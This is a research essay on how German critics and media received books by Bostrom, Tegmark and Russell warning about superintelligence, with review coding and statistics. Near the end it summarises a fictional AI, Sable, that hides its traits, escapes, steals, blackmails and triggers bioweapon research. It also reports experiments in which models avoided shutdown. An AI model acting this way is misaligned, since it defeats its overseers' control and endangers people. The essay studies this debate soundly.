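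Russell's answer in his sixth chapter, on the AI debate, is better because it does not depend on a date. How early people should start worrying depends on both when the danger will arrive and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. A critic who thinks superintelligence is fifty years away would also have to show that the control problem can be solved in less time.

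Russell was reluctant to say publicly when superintelligence might arrive. Dihal recounts that Russell told a World Economic Forum meeting it might come within his children's lifetime, stressing that this was off the record. A newspaper article about the remark appeared less than two hours later.

Russell had once shared the sceptics' view. He told Handelsblatt (2026) that when he wrote the textbook in the 1990s, risky AI seemed very far away, and he assumed researchers would find ways to prevent the dangers once they became visible. He changed his mind during a sabbatical in Paris between 2012 and 2014. In 2022 Kolossa remarked that the language model GPT-3 wrote nicer texts than some people do on a bad day, and progress since then has been much faster than the half-century estimate suggested.

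### What might explain the amount of coverage?

It is not yet known how much coverage the translation received, because some outlets have not been checked. If the general press did give it little coverage, several hypotheses could explain why.

The publisher may be one reason for any lack of coverage of "Human Compatible" in the general press, since mitp's press contacts are mostly in the computing trade. But the FAZ reviewed the book within weeks, so mitp's name did not keep it out of a leading Feuilleton.

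The English title may have mattered less to editors, who also saw a long German subtitle, than it does to anyone looking for reviews today. A search for "Human Compatible" returns mostly English pages, so it may miss some German reviews. The English edition may also have reduced interest in the German one. Physik Journal had already covered the English edition in April and had little reason to review the same book again in the summer.

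The pandemic made it harder for a foreign author to promote a book in person. Russell's public lecture for the Technical University of Vienna on 8 September 2020 was held only online (Vitt, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). But the organisers streamed and recorded the talks in the series, so he may have reached more people than in a lecture hall. The pandemic could have reduced readings and festival appearances without affecting reviews, which critics can write at home.

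Editors may also have felt that they had already covered the warning with Bostrom in 2014 and Tegmark in 2017. Reinhard Heil, introducing an interview with the novelist Karl Olsberg in 2024, gives a reason to doubt this. He writes that uncontrollable AI was long only a subject for science fiction, and that politicians and the media have debated it more since the success of ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022. If he is right, most Germans had hardly heard the warning by 2020, so they were not tired of it. But some book editors could have been tired of a subject that was still new to their readers.

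Later interest in Russell fits Heil's account. Stöcker's notice appeared in the summer after ChatGPT's release. In January 2026, *It's time to get rid of the CEO* (Bomke, 2026) presented Russell to business readers as an optimist about technology who had begun to warn about it.

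## Who took up the books outside the review pages?

Searches found no German-language talk show, radio programme or newspaper interview from 2017 to 2020 in which Tegmark or Russell appeared. Other writers brought the subject to a wider German public. The philosopher Richard David Precht probably reached the most readers, with a 2020 bestseller in which he dismisses the danger from AI and attacks Bostrom by name.

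### Broadcasts, interviews and lectures

There were only six searches, and only one was for Russell. They covered the cultural channel 3sat, Deutschlandfunk, interviews in general, and the Swiss broadcaster SRF, which airs the long philosophical talk show "Sternstunde Philosophie". They did not cover festival programmes or ARD and ZDF, Germany's main public television networks. Old broadcasts are also hard to find because German law has long required public broadcasters to take many programmes offline after a fixed period. Tegmark or Russell may therefore have appeared on German television or radio without leaving much trace online.

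Three events from these years come closest to an appearance before a German-speaking audience, and all of them involve Russell.

| Date | Event | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Presentation of the film "Slaughterbots" at a United Nations meeting in Geneva | Weapons |
| 2019 | Interview with Wiederstein for the getAbstract Journal | Superintelligence and human preferences |
| 8 September 2020 | Online public lecture for the Technical University of Vienna | Control of AI, judging by the title |

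The Geneva event had an international audience, and the interview and the lecture both have English titles. None of the three would have introduced Russell to German talk show viewers.

The earliest German newspaper interview found with either author is from January 2026, when Russell spoke to Handelsblatt at DLD, a technology conference in Munich. The interviewer, Bomke, introduces him through his textbook, which more than 1,500 universities use. Russell argued that general AI systems can do harm in too many ways to list in advance, so he wanted "rote Linien" (red lines) for clearly unacceptable acts. His examples were an AI that copies itself without human permission, one that poses as a human, and one that advises terrorists on building biological weapons. The first is closest to the control problem, while the last involves people misusing a machine, which was also the subject of Russell's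 film eight years earlier.

### "Slaughterbots"

Russell made "Slaughterbots", a seven-minute fictional film about autonomous weapons, with Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. The campaign page *The urgent fight to stop Slaughterbots* dates the film's release to 13 November 2017, the month "Leben 3.0" probably reached German bookshops. Crowder (2017), who interviewed Russell for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, calls him the film's "prime mover".

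The film begins with the head of an invented company, StratoEnergetics, showing an audience a tiny drone that recognises faces, dodges and carries an explosive charge. The drone blows open a dummy's skull. In a later scene, a swarm of these drones flies into a lecture hall and kills particular students, having used social media to identify people who shared a critical video. Russell appears at the end and, according to Cussins (2017) in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*, warns that the technology already exists and that time to act is running out. He presented the film in Geneva at an event that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots hosted during the UN talks.

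The drones in the film pose a different danger from the one in the two books' most disputed chapters. They do exactly what their owners want, so nobody has lost control of them in Bostrom's sense, and they need only enough intelligence to find a face and fly towards it. A viewer could support a ban on such weapons and still think superintelligence is a fantasy. But the film does illustrate Tegmark's point about the heat-seeking missile, that a machine can pursue a target without understanding anything.

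The clearest sign of German coverage of the film is the headline "Horrorvideo soll Verbot autonomer Waffen voranbringen" (horror video meant to advance a ban on autonomous weapons) on heise online, the news site of c't's publisher. The item appeared on 14 November, the day after the film's release. Its teaser mentions activists and the UN talks but doesn't name the film, so the item is very likely, but not certainly, about it. The headline is among the related links under *Verhandlungen über Killerroboter in Genf* (Bode, 2017), heise's report on the Geneva talks. That page also shows how many comments readers had left on heise's other articles about such weapons by 29 November 2017.

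| Date | Subject of the article | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2016 | Computer scientist Hans-Jörg Kreowski warns of killer robots | 265 |
| 31 January 2017 | Experts in Berlin discuss rules for robot weapons | 60 |
| 6 July 2017 | Military robots and the fight against terrorists | 196 |
| 14 November 2017 | The "horror video" | 175 |
| 18 November 2017 | Bode on the talks in Geneva | 200 |

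The video did not provoke an unusual amount of discussion among readers of heise, who had been arguing about killer robots for at least a year. They commented most on Kreowski's warning at a conference of the association that later published Kolossa's review of Russell. Comment counts are a crude measure, since a few people can fill a thread by quarrelling, but they suggest that these readers knew the subject before Russell's video appeared.

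Bode's report covers the week in which Russell presented the film but does not mention it. She explains that government representatives had discussed autonomous weapons informally since 2014 and were now meeting for the first time as a formal expert group. Twenty-one states supported a ban. The United States, China and Russia, among the most advanced in developing such weapons, did not support new legal rules.

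Her report also differs from the film about the technology. Russell warned that the weapons were already possible. Bode thinks the public underestimates how autonomous existing weapons are but overestimates what "intelligent" ones will soon be able to do, because people still picture the Terminator. As an existing weapon, she cites the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun that a person normally operates by remote control but that can also work alone. She doubts that armed forces would want weapons that decide without human involvement, since commanders need control and predictability. This is a reasonable argument about armies, but it does not answer the film, because CHAI's *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017) describes drones in the hands of assassins and terrorists, who may not care whether a weapon is predictable.

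Bode ends with the loss of human control over decisions about life and death. "Kontrolle" has yet another meaning in this weapons debate, usually that a person selects or approves each target. An army could keep a person in charge of every shot without helping to solve the control problem that worries Bostrom and Russell.

The film remained a standard opening for articles about autonomous weapons. The German international broadcaster DW began an English-language report with it in August 2018, when it had more than 2.5 million views, and quoted the campaigner Thomas Küchenmeister, who denied that it was just science fiction. Belser (2022) also opened a Swiss article with the film, recalling that many media had discussed it, before turning to a UN report about armed drones in Libya. Belser credits the film to "a group of scientists". German readers of "Leben 3.0" could also miss the film's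 connection to Tegmark, because the author's note in the paperback omits his institute. The film made killer drones familiar to many people, but there is no sign that it led German readers to either book.

### Precht's attack on the prophets

Precht's book came out on 15 June 2020, within weeks of the German edition of "Human Compatible". Precht's was on the Spiegel bestseller list for weeks that autumn, and its paperback reached a sixth printing in December 2025. Many Germans who never read Bostrom, Tegmark or Russell therefore probably encountered the idea of superintelligence through Precht, who rejects it.

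Precht (2020) does not name Tegmark or Russell in the opening chapters of *Künstliche Intelligenz und der Sinn des Lebens*, and whether he does later is unconfirmed. In those chapters he describes Bostrom as a Swedish philosopher and "IT-Visionär", and accuses four older futurists, Hans Moravec, Marvin Minsky, Frank Tipler and Vernor Vinge, of telling stories about machines with souls and human immortality. He dated his preface early April 2020, too early to have used the published German translation of Russell, but the English edition had been out for six months and "Leben 3.0" for more than two years.

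Precht is particularly annoyed by Bostrom's hope for a "barmherzigen und triumphalen" (merciful and triumphant) use of humanity's cosmic inheritance. He finds the talk of triumph worthy of a Caesar. The offence is partly due to the translation, since Bostrom's English word is "jubilant", which suggests joy more than conquest. Precht also objects, regardless of the wording, that Bostrom's mercy doesn't address a single present-day social or ecological problem. This is a fair description of the emphasis in "Superintelligenz", but the charge would be harder to make against Tegmark, who writes about jobs and weapons, or Russell, who has a chapter on the misuse of AI.

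The ecological crisis is central to Precht's case. He tells the history of computing alongside the history of environmentalism and finds that the two rarely meet. He compares humanity to a madman who knows his cellar is on fire and feverishly extends his attic. He argues that digital technology makes the crisis worse. It caused just under 4 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions when he wrote, and he cites physicists at McMaster University in Canada who expected its emissions to reach about half those of all the world's transport by 2040. He counts more than ten million robots in the world and only 400,000 elephants.

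Precht calls it "zutiefst unwahrscheinlich" (deeply unlikely) that intelligent machines will threaten human existence in the coming decades. He adds that if they did, people would by then have left them little to destroy. The remark is witty but a weak argument. Even a planet badly damaged by climate change could have billions of people on it, and their deaths would be just as catastrophic.

He thinks there is a great danger that the present age will be the last that any human remembers, and blames the pursuit of profit. He also fears that people will try to escape their biology and become "posthuman". So he accepts that there are existential risks, but differs from Bostrom over which one is likely. Like Dihal, he thinks other dangers are more urgent than the one from machines, but he goes further and calls that one improbable.

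His reason is that machines lack real intelligence. He says AI has something to do with intelligence, hardly anything with understanding and nothing with reason. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without knowing what Go is or why people play games. Human thinking depends on emotion and intuition, and no "Zielfunktion" (objective function) fixes its limits in advance.

Russell could agree with almost all of this. He warns that engineers give machines fixed objectives, and that a sufficiently capable machine is more dangerous because it cannot question its objective. Precht finds the same limitation reassuring, but he would need to show that a machine without human understanding must also remain too weak to do great harm. AlphaGo is an awkward example for that argument, because it defeated one of the best players in the world at a game it did not understand.

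Precht also writes that AI researchers have predicted human-like intelligence within a decade ever since the 1960s and have been wrong every time. He is right that early researchers were far too confident, but Russell made no such prediction. Precht's own forecast, that little would change in the foreseeable future, was a poor one. The language models that became famous soon afterwards are also statistical systems, but they do much more than recognise patterns.

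One proposal in Precht's book bears directly on Russell's remedy. According to the blurb, Precht wants a ban on all "ethische Programmierung" of computers and robots, because a machine that judges people makes society less humane. Russell does not want to give machines a moral code either, but his machines would estimate what people want, and their designers would have to decide how to weigh one person's wishes against another's and whether to ignore malicious ones. A lawmaker could easily count that as ethical programming, in which case the ban would forbid Russell's design but still allow a machine that only maximises clicks.

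Precht's publisher advertises the book with a line from the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel, whose writer hopes the "clever essay" will find readers who use their natural intelligence to see through the hype about AI. "Hype" usually means exaggerated promises, but Precht treats Bostrom's warning as part of the hype too, so a reader who agreed with him would distrust both the promises and the warning.

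### Kirschfeld's reply

The biologist Kuno Kirschfeld, a former director at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, answered Precht in the political magazine Cicero on 6 December 2020. In *Das schiefe Bild des Richard David Precht*, Kirschfeld (2020) accuses Precht of ignoring German research, above all Cyber Valley, a research network around Stuttgart and Tübingen. He fears that such a negative book will encourage people who are already hostile to science. He does not mention Bostrom, Tegmark or Russell, or discuss whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

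Much of the reply concerns profit, because Precht had written that nearly all AI serves to increase control and earnings. Kirschfeld picks out projects with other aims from the 735 papers that the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems listed for 2016 to 2018. In one, researchers built a robot arm with artificial muscles that learns table tennis by trial and error. In another, they loaded red blood cells with a cancer drug, attached bacteria to propel them, and added iron particles so that a magnetic field could steer them to a tumour. These examples refute the claim that money is the only motive, but a handful of papers out of 735 cannot show how common other motives are. Kirschfeld himself also lists Daimler, BMW, Porsche and Amazon as partners in Cyber Valley.

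He also points out an inconsistency in Precht's argument. In the last ten pages, Precht welcomes AI in medicine and in the maintenance of factory machines, and explains that he seldom mentioned such uses because they have no bearing on the meaning of life. That may be a good reason to leave them out of a philosophical essay, but Precht should still have counted them before saying what nearly all AI is for.

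Kirschfeld is less convincing when he says that Google, Apple and Facebook, the companies Precht criticises, belong to information technology and not to AI. But AlphaGo came from DeepMind, which Google owned.

Precht and Kirschfeld come closest to discussing superintelligence when they argue about the philosopher Günther Anders. Anders warned that people come to believe they may, and even must, do whatever they are able to do. Precht complains that the "Apostel der Superintelligenz" have not heard this warning. Kirschfeld replies that Cyber Valley has an ethics board, whose members include a representative of the climate movement Fridays for Future. But Precht was talking about people who predict or want superintelligence, and an ethics board in Tübingen has no authority over them. Kirschfeld also does not say whether the board considers Russell's question of what would happen if the research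 succeeded completely.

Their quarrel over cybernetics is also related to Russell's argument. Precht had told Der Spiegel in August 2020 that Silicon Valley sees people as reflex mechanisms, like rats in a laboratory, and he blamed cybernetics for this view. Kirschfeld explains that Norbert Wiener, the founder of the field, actually studied control loops. A helmsman, for example, compares the ship's heading with the course he wants and turns the rudder to reduce the difference. A refrigerator does the same with temperature, and the pupil of the eye with light. Engineers can calculate when such a loop will become unstable and how to prevent it. Kirschfeld does not mention Wiener's later worry, which Russell quotes, that people might give the wrong goal to a machine they could no longer interrupt, a problem that a stable control loop does not solve.

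Nobody in this exchange defended the warning. Precht thought it distracted people from climate change. Kirschfeld was concerned about the reputation of German laboratories and had no reason to bring it up.

### Other German writers

Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz did not share Precht's view. In a newspaper essay of 2 December 2017 (Metzinger 2017), he imagines a compassionate superintelligence that studies conscious life and finds that living beings hardly ever achieve a positive or even neutral balance of experience. The superintelligence also finds that suffering is more than the opposite of happiness, because it brings an urgent need for change and often a sense of losing control or of the self falling apart. If pleasure cannot make up for this, a machine that cared about living beings might conclude that it would be kinder if no living beings existed.

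The danger here comes from compassion, a value most people would want a machine to have, rather than from a silly goal such as making paperclips. Russell's approach may avoid it, since his machines would follow people's preferences and most people prefer to stay alive, however a machine might score their lives. Metzinger's machine would have to overrule those preferences on the ground that people misjudge their own experience, much as Kahneman's volunteers did when they chose the longer trial in cold water. Metzinger's essay appeared only weeks after "Leben 3.0", but whether he drew on the book is unconfirmed.

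In later years German writers cited Russell more as an authority than as the author of a particular book. An interview by Heil in *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* names him alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as someone who has warned of uncontrollable AI for years. It identifies him by his textbook, which it wrongly describes as a standard work on neural networks, although the book covers the whole of AI.

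### Official bodies

The Federal Agency for Civic Education, a government body that publishes material on politics for schools and the public, devoted an issue of its magazine to AI in early 2018. According to the summary of APuZ (2018), the issue includes an essay by Ulrich Eberl, who reviewed "Leben 3.0" for Physik Journal two years later. Eberl asks whether smart machines will remain "beherrschbar" (controllable), a less ambiguous word than "Kontrolle". Also in the issue, the computer scientist Raúl Rojas tells the novelist and philosopher Thea Dorn that he cannot imagine robots with feelings. Dorn thinks people should follow such visions through to the end anyway.

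A state-funded magazine raised a version of the control problem within months of the publication of "Leben 3.0". It is unconfirmed whether Eberl or any other contributor cited the book. Eberl had written his own books on AI and could have raised the question independently of Tegmark.

It is also unknown whether the Bundestag's AI commission cited either book in its final report of 2020. Its members could have read Tegmark in German throughout their work, but the translation of Russell's book came out only a few months before they finished. A citation alone would not show that they took a position on superintelligence, because they could have cited Tegmark on autonomous weapons or Russell on the definition of AI.

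## How do the reviews compare with those of Bostrom's book?

The only German-language review of "Superintelligenz" found in the searches is favourable to Bostrom's warning. Ulrich Eberl wrote it for the April 2020 column in Physik Journal that also covers Tegmark and Russell. The Suhrkamp edition was six years old by then, so the review is weak evidence of what critics thought in 2014. The searches ended early, and newspapers may well have reviewed the book when it came out.

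### Eberl on "Superintelligenz"

Eberl begins by saying that the book "hat die Ängste vor superintelligenten Maschinen erst so richtig befeuert" (really fuelled the fears of superintelligent machines). According to Eberl, Bostrom asks what could happen if an intelligence explosion made machines better than people at everything, including logical thinking, creativity and strategic planning. Such an AI could very quickly reach the "technological singularity", which Eberl defines as the point at which it surpasses humanity's combined intelligence. He wonders what role people would then have, and whether the machine might keep them in a kind of zoo, as people keep chimpanzees.

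Eberl thinks Bostrom worked out his thought experiment rigorously. He finds the book not very easy to read but calls it "eine wichtige Mahnung" (an important warning) to everyone involved in developing AI. His only complaint is about style, so it does not count as resistance.

Eberl's summary understates Bostrom's claim. He never mentions extinction, and the comparison with zoo animals implies that people would survive. Such a life would still be an existential catastrophe in the broad sense, because humanity would have permanently lost its prospects. Eberl also leaves out the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, so his readers learn that machines might overtake people but not why such machines would harm them.

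Eberl calls the warning important "wegen seiner erschreckenden Folgerungen" (because of its frightening conclusions), but he gives no opinion on how likely those conclusions are.

Two philosophers at German universities also examined Bostrom's argument, but neither wrote a German-language review. Thorn, in Düsseldorf, wrote *Nick Bostrom, Superintelligence*, an English-language review of the English edition. He calls the book systematic, scholarly and relatively comprehensive, and says its subject is a very important field of study if Bostrom's arguments are correct. Betz's handout for the Karlsruhe seminar reconstructs the argument but does not review the book.

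### How to code a review

The coding depends on whether the reviewer personally accepts that advanced AI could be catastrophic. A reviewer can resist this claim by denying either half of Bostrom's conclusion as Betz reconstructs it, for instance by arguing that machines will never become so capable, or that very capable machines would be harmless.

- **Favourable:** the reviewer endorses the claim or calls the warning justified or important.
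- **Mixed:** the reviewer accepts part of the claim and disputes another part.
- **Hostile:** the reviewer denies the claim or considers the danger too unlikely to take seriously.
- **No verdict:** the reviewer only reports what the author thinks.

Only complete German-language reviews count, and a column that covers several books counts as one review for each. Interviews, seminar papers and quotations chosen by a publisher do not count. Objections to the style, the length or the proposed remedy do not make a review hostile.

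Dorothea Kolossa's 2022 review of "Human Compatible" is clearly favourable. Kolossa herself accepts that the danger is real, and her open questions are only about the remedy.

Eberl's notice on Bostrom is harder to classify. "Fuelled the fears" could be a compliment to the book's influence or a hint that the fears are exaggerated, and a "thought experiment" need not describe anything real. But Eberl calls the warning important to all AI developers, which he would not do if he thought it baseless. The notice is therefore favourable, although another coder could reasonably choose "no verdict".

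| | "Superintelligenz" | "Leben 3.0" | "Human Compatible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews found | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Favourable | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hostile | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No verdict | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Most frequent objection to the thesis | None | None | None |
| Other reservations | Not easy to read | Hardly any scenario is pleasant | The remedy leaves large questions open |

The FAZ's review of Russell is missing from the table because only mitp's excerpts from it turned up.

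### What four reviews can settle

None of the four reviews is hostile, but that is compatible with a great deal of hostility elsewhere. Suppose the reviews found were a random sample of all the German reviews of a book. With n reviews and no hostile one among them, the highest share of hostile reviews that the sample does not rule out, at the usual 95 per cent level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Reviews found, none hostile | Hostile share still possible |
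|---|---|
| 1 | 95 per cent |
| 2 | 78 per cent |
| 4 | 53 per cent |
| 29 | 10 per cent |

So nearly all the reviews of "Superintelligenz" or "Leben 3.0" could have been hostile. To show that at most a tenth of a book's reviews were hostile, a researcher would need 29 reviews, none of them hostile.

The comparison between the books is just as weak. The only review of Bostrom's book is favourable, compared with one of the three reviews of the other two books. Assigning the four verdicts at random would give Bostrom's book a favourable one half the time, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

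Four reviews are too few to settle the comparison, whatever the result. Even if the one review of Bostrom's book had been hostile and the other three favourable, chance alone would produce that pattern one time in four. To have a good chance of detecting a realistic difference, such as 40 per cent hostile reviews for Bostrom and 20 per cent for Russell, a researcher would need about 80 reviews of each book.

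The sample is also worse than a random one, because three of the four reviews come from a single column and Eberl wrote two of them. The result also depends on what counts as a review. If Precht's bestseller, which attacks Bostrom, were included, Bostrom would have one favourable and one hostile verdict. Even then, if the five verdicts were assigned to the books at random, Bostrom would receive the only hostile one 40 per cent of the time.

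### One column, three books

The Physik Journal column is still the best evidence available, because its three notices appeared in the same month, in the same short format and for the same readers. Eberl wrote two of them, those on Bostrom's and Tegmark's books.

Writing in a magazine for physicists, Eberl called Bostrom's book an important warning and gave no verdict on Tegmark's. This counts slightly against the idea that Tegmark's profession protected him. If a philosopher's warning met more resistance than a physicist's, Eberl should have been harder on Bostrom, particularly in such a magazine. But he may have praised Bostrom's book because it had started the debate, in which case his praise reflects the book's influence more than Bostrom's field.

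The comparison with Russell's book is looser because Huber, not Eberl, reviewed it. Huber gives no verdict on the danger, but that may be because he offers fewer opinions on this subject than Eberl does.

In the column, Eberl and Huber also treat an author's expertise as a reason to trust an explanation of how AI works. They introduce Russell and Norvig's textbook as the work of a well-known Berkeley professor of computer science and a research director at Google. Huber points out that three of the leading researchers in the field wrote "Deep Learning", another textbook. But when he discusses Russell's warning, he mentions Russell and Norvig's textbook only to say who Russell is.

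Kolossa does much the same. She supports the warning with points about cost functions and the off switch, not with Russell's reputation. She calls his textbook a standard work of "klassischen KI" (classical AI) only in a note on the author after her argument.

None of the three reviewers gives an author's discipline as a reason to believe or doubt the danger. The clearest German example of that reasoning is the publisher mitp's claim, in a blurb, that nobody can judge AI better than Russell, but an advertisement does not show what critics thought. Precht, by contrast, may have meant to lower Bostrom's standing by calling him an "IT-Visionär".

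### Other possible explanations

Even if a larger search found that critics were gentler with Tegmark and Russell than with Bostrom, the three men's professions would be only one possible reason, because the books also differ in many other ways.

| | "Superintelligenz" | "Leben 3.0" | "Human Compatible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's field | Philosophy | Physics | Computer science |
| German edition | 2014 | 2017 | 2020 |
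| Publisher | Literature and theory | General | Computing |
| Main chapter on near-term topics | None | About 15 per cent of the text | About 11 per cent of the text |
| Remedy | Many options, all with difficulties | Safety research and public debate | A new design for AI |
| Author known for | Work on humanity's future | Cosmology | The standard textbook |

The date of the reviews is probably the most plausible rival explanation. Critics in 2020 had seen AlphaGo and years of growing coverage, so they may have found powerful machines easier to imagine than critics in 2014 did. The four reviews offer no way to test this, because they all date from 2020 or later.

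Physik Journal reviewed books from Suhrkamp, Ullstein and Penguin side by side, and nothing in the notices suggests that the publisher affected the verdict. A publisher can still influence which editors notice a book and what they expect from it. Suhrkamp, for example, advertises its edition of Bostrom's book as having an "eminent politische Botschaft" (eminently political message), although Bostrom presents the danger mainly as a question of philosophy.

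Eberl, Huber and Kolossa all work on AI or write about it. None is a humanities critic, though such critics write much of the Feuilleton. The philosopher Precht rejected the warning, while Thorn, also a philosopher, treated Bostrom's book as serious scholarship. Two people are too few to show how philosophers in general reacted.

**Near-term topics.** Eberl was most approving of Bostrom, who says the least about near-term topics such as jobs and weapons, even though a book that discusses them may seem more reasonable to a critic who is worried about the present. As the table shows, Russell's chapter on the misuse of AI takes up a smaller share of his book than Tegmark's chapter on the near future does of his. Russell's reputation as the more practical author probably owes more to examples such as social media, which he uses to explain his main argument.

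Readers may accept a warning more easily if the author also offers a remedy. Kolossa says the danger seems unsolvable as long as engineers give AI an explicit cost function, and she calls Russell's alternative convincing and perhaps the most important idea for aligning AI with human values. This explains her enthusiasm for the book, but not why she accepted the danger, which she presents as her own view before she introduces Russell. Eberl also found Bostrom's warning important, although Bostrom has no remedy that he fully trusts.

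All three authors were prominent, but in different circles. Suhrkamp introduces Bostrom as an Oxford professor and director of two research programmes, and mentions an award and a place on Foreign Policy's list of 100 leading global thinkers. Ullstein's 2019 paperback of "Leben 3.0" lists Tegmark's book on cosmology, "Unser mathematisches Universum", among the publisher's own titles, so some readers would have known him before he wrote about AI. Russell's textbook had made him famous among computer scientists but not among newspaper readers.

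Russell, an AI professor, and Tegmark, a physicist, also endorsed the book by Bostrom, a philosopher. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, quotes both men on its page for "Superintelligence". Russell says Bostrom "makes a persuasive case", and Tegmark describes him as one of the world's clearest thinkers. A critic who respected their fields therefore had some reason to respect Bostrom's warning too, which would make it harder to see any difference in how reviewers treated the three professions.

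An invented example shows why three books cannot separate these explanations. Suppose a researcher scored the resistance to Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell as 6, 4 and 2. The German editions came out three years apart, so the date alone fits the scores perfectly:

resistance = 6 − 2 × (year − 2014) ÷ 3

The author's field also fits the scores perfectly, if books by philosophers score 6, those by physicists 4 and those by AI professors 2. So does the publisher, or any combination of date and field. More reviews from the years of publication would make the scores more accurate, but date, field and publisher would still change together from book to book, so their effects could not be separated.

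A researcher could separate them by comparing books that share one feature and differ in another, such as warnings by a philosopher and a computer scientist published in the same season. The researcher could also compare what one critic wrote about the same book years apart.

### A later case

In September 2026 the Catholic news agency KNA reviewed "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The two work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, and neither is a professor. They also make a much stronger claim than Bostrom does, arguing that a superintelligence will certainly wipe out humanity unless people stop developing more powerful AI.

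Linß (2026), in *Maschine gegen Mensch*, acknowledges that the authors' fear sounds like alarmism to many people, but finds that they can explain it "durchaus plausibel" (quite plausibly). She does not say that extinction is certain, but the review counts as favourable because the coding rule requires only that she accept that AI could be catastrophic.

The book includes a story about an AI called Sable. It secretly develops peculiarities and, once its makers release it, spreads through company networks. It pays for more computer chips by stealing cryptocurrency and blackmailing people with stolen data. In the end it sets off research into deadly viruses that humanity has no defense against. It doesn't matter to Yudkowsky and Soares whether Sable becomes conscious, only whether it has intentions.

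Sable resembles Tegmark's Prometheus, though Prometheus remains under its owners' control. Kirkus Reviews called Tegmark's book "often wildly speculative" in 2017, whereas Linß found it oppressive how closely Sable resembled reality. She mentions a growing number of reports about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, doing things nobody had trained them to do. The critics, books and languages differ, but the contrast fits the idea that the date matters, since critics probably find such a story more believable when similar events are in the news.

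Linß's favourable review also shows that a warning can be well received without a professor's authority, though a professor might have had an even better reception. Linß calls the authors "KI-Forscher" (AI researchers) and "Wissenschaftler" (scientists), so her readers met them as experts even without the title.

Several other explanations are no easier to separate in this case. The English original had reached the New York Times bestseller list in 2025, and the book also proposes a remedy. It calls for an agreement among powers such as the United States, Britain, China and Russia, like those that control nuclear weapons. Linß thinks this is hardly politically feasible at the moment, but she still finds the arguments for acting quickly important. Like Kolossa, she doubts the remedy but does not dismiss the danger.

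She also sees many signs that AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are mainly pursuing their own business interests in the debate. But she does not dismiss the danger as marketing, because aligning AI with human wishes remains an unsolved problem that gets worse as the systems improve.

### How the forecasts turned out

None of the reviewers in the table made a firm prediction about what AI would never be able to do. Huber said that something needed for superhuman AI was still missing but did not name it, and Eberl did not commit to a date. Kolossa came closest when she remarked in 2022 that many of the limits on AI were disappearing, though she was not sure whether to call them technical or cognitive.

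Her caution was justified. In later experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, three leading models avoided being switched off, much as she had expected, even though their task was harmless.

Precht's forecast that little would change turned out much worse. The expert view that human-level machines were half a century away did too, if the pace since 2020 is any guide. In 2019 even Russell put long-term planning first among the abilities that machines lacked. By September 2026, according to Linß, the worry was about agents that acted on their own initiative, and AI companies said they still had this behaviour under control.

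These mistakes undermine the objection that machines will remain too weak to be dangerous. They do not show the other half of Bostrom's conclusion, that catastrophe is likely once machines are strong enough. A critic who rejected only that second claim in 2014 could still defend that position in 2026.

Some of Hanson's objections to "Leben 3.0" have held up better than others. He doubted that a machine could first become generally intelligent and then master particular tasks, but developers now train one model on a huge range of text and use it for many jobs. His doubt that a small team could do this in secret with little data or hardware is better supported. The leading models need enormous amounts of both, and several companies have built them at about the same time.
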